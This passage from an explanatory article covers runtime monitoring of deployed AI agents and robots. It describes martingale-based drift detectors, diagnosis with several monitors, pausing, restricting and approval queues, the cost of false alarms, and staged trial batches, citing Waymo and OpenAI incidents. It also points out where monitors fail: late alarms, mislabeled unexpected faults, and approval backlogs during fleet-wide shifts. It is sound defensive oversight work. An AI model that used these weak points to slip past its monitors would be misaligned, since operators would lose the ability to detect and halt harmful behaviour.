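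This suggests that a batch test could warn the operator when the within-episode monitor has become unreliable, but the warning may come late. In one set of simulations from the same study, a maximum mean discrepancy test took a median of 17 episodes to detect a change of condition. In all six sets, retraining the monitor on recent episodes after each alarm made its rankings worse than leaving it alone, because retraining discarded what the monitor had already learned. A sensible response to the alarm is to supervise the agent more closely while the monitor keeps learning.

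In the longest simulated tasks, the learning monitor raised an alarm in 48% of failing episodes before the time at which the fastest successful episode finished, compared with 39% for the fixed monitor. Jadhav and colleagues note that an alarm this early does not mean the robot could still recover. Stopping an episode also hides its outcome, which the monitor could have learned from.

### Finding the cause with several martingales

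An operator can pause an agent knowing only that something has shifted, but needs to know what shifted to repair it. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (Hindy, Luo et al., 2024) runs several recency monitors at once, each on a different part of the system. On the simulated runway, one monitor compares camera images and another compares estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. If the camera degrades, the images change first. At a new airport, where the runway has a different width and the aircraft takes different paths, the estimates change first. The first monitor to reach 100 therefore indicates the probable cause.

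In one experiment, the image monitor detected camera noise after 15.5 runs on average, and the second monitor after 26. At a new airport, the image monitor took 23 runs and the second monitor took 16. In every trial, the monitor that matched the type of shift raised the alarm first. A third monitor, added later to detect changes in brightness, was first in 89% of trials with such a change. The image monitor was first in the other 11%, because a change in brightness also changes the image. The diagnosis comes from which monitor raises the alarm first, so it adds no delay.

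The team then applied different repairs and measured the error in the aircraft's estimated position. The matching repair is to install a new camera if the shift comes from camera noise, and to retrain with extra weight on recent images if it comes from a new airport.

| Shift | Error before | No repair | Retraining with equal weights | Repair meant for the other shift | Matching repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
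| Camera noise | 0.17 | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
| New airport | 0.17 | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.759 | 0.225 |

A new camera at a new airport barely reduced the error. Ordinary retraining helped in both cases but left the error at least two and a half times its original size.

In a longer simulation of 1,000 runs, shifts occurred at random, once every 100 runs on average. The team compared making repairs after an alarm with doing all the repairs every 100 runs. There were no crashes with the monitors and 5.6 on average with the schedule. Scheduling repairs twice as often gave a slightly lower average error than the monitors, but there were still 3.8 crashes. A shift soon after a scheduled repair could cause a crash within 45 runs, while the monitors typically took 15 to 25 runs to raise an alarm. But the simulated repairs took effect at once. A real operator has to order a camera, or collect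 and label images of the new runway, and would have to keep the aircraft on the ground in the meantime.

Each monitor is designed for a cause that someone thought of in advance. An unexpected fault will still set off whichever monitor it affects first, and will be mislabeled. More monitors also mean more false alarms. If each monitor's false alarm rate is limited to 1%, the combined limit for ten monitors is 10%. Fine distinctions between causes may be hard to make in any case. The classifiers that Zuniga and colleagues trained to diagnose artificial faults scored only about 0.49 at identifying which of ten mechanisms was responsible, much lower than their scores for identifying the affected part of the system or the responsible party.

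### Choosing a response

A full pause prevents further harmful actions but can do harm if the agent stops in the wrong place. In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped and blocked traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of the danger of hundreds of frozen taxis during an earthquake, flood or fire. Waymo paused its service during the outage by directing the cars to pull over and park, then returning them to their depots in waves. A software agent also needs a safe stopping point, because pausing it after it deletes the old copy of a database but before it writes the new one would leave the system without a database.

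Restricting an agent's actions lets it continue part of its work. It might read but not write, draft messages without sending them, or drive at half speed. After a security incident in 2026, OpenAI paused all runs in its research clusters in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. The pause gave the company time to work out which restrictions it needed. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then checked each workload before letting it resume.

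Asking a person to approve doubtful actions works well when doubts are rare and unrelated, but a shift that affects the whole fleet raises many doubts at once. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, though they sometimes ask a person for confirmation. During a large power cut, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in requests, a backlog and slow replies that added to the congestion. The same method had worked in smaller outages.

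A hundred agents running ten-minute episodes complete 600 episodes an hour. If one episode in 20 needs an approval that takes two minutes, one person can just keep up. If a shift causes every episode to need approval, the operator needs 20 people. An operator who relies on human approval should therefore decide beforehand how long the queue may grow before the agents pause automatically.

Retraining is the slowest response, since it usually requires new labels and a new round of tests. It doesn't prevent harm in the meantime, so the operator must first pause or restrict the agent, and will need a new reference set after retraining.

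### The price of a false pause

Suppose an operator tests weekly at the 5% level, which gives about 2.6 false alarms a year. If one harmful shift occurs each year and the test detects it 90% of the time, only about a quarter of all alarms are genuine. Pausing 100 agents for an hour after an alarm loses 600 episodes of work. A genuine shift would cause about six harmful episodes in that hour, so the pause prevents 1.5 on average. It is worthwhile only if the harm from one such episode is at least 400 times the value of an ordinary episode, which is easily true of a crash but not of a badly worded email.

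Pauses also have less obvious drawbacks. OpenAI halted reinforcement-learning training on its latest models for two weeks in 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards, and reports that the halt was very costly and delayed its research. It estimates that monitoring alone adds about 20% to the computing being monitored.

Testing whether the agent's current decision is still good enough can avoid needless pauses. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses a window of recent data to estimate how much better the best available decision would be than the current one. Its method raises an alarm only when the difference exceeds a tolerance, so it ignores shifts that leave the current decision adequate. It uses one part of the window to find the better decision and another to evaluate it.

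An operator can also respond more strongly as the evidence grows. With recency prediction, the operator could restrict the agents when the score reaches 20 and pause them when it reaches 100. Without a shift, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. If the network is right 80% of the time, the score takes about 17 episodes to reach 20 and 26 to reach 100, so the restriction would begin about nine episodes before the pause. A false alarm would usually cause only some inconvenience.

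### Testing a first batch before the agent acts alone

When the operator knows that conditions are about to change, because the agent is moving to a new hospital or receiving an update, the operator can run the test before giving the agent full access. The agent first works through a trial batch in which it can do no lasting damage, for example by proposing actions that a person carries out or by working in a copy of the real system. It gets permission to send payments or delete files only after the batch passes. OpenAI did something similar with its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which was still on hold in August 2026 while the company studied smaller runs.

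If the agent needs 309 trial episodes, they delay the launch by two days with one agent or half an hour with 100, but the three harmful episodes the operator would otherwise expect do no damage. Experts can also check safety directly by examining all 309 episodes. If they find no harmful one, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below about 1%. To show that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 episodes without a harmful one.

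The reference episodes have to come from the same restricted mode. An agent that can only propose actions sees different consequences from one that carries them out, so a comparison with ordinary episodes could raise an alarm even if the new hospital is just like the old one. A trial in the restricted mode also cannot reveal problems that arise only after the agent starts to act. The operator can grant permissions in stages, starting with actions that are easy to undo, and record a new reference set at each stage. A passing batch also cannot rule out a later shift, so the monitor has to keep running after the launch.
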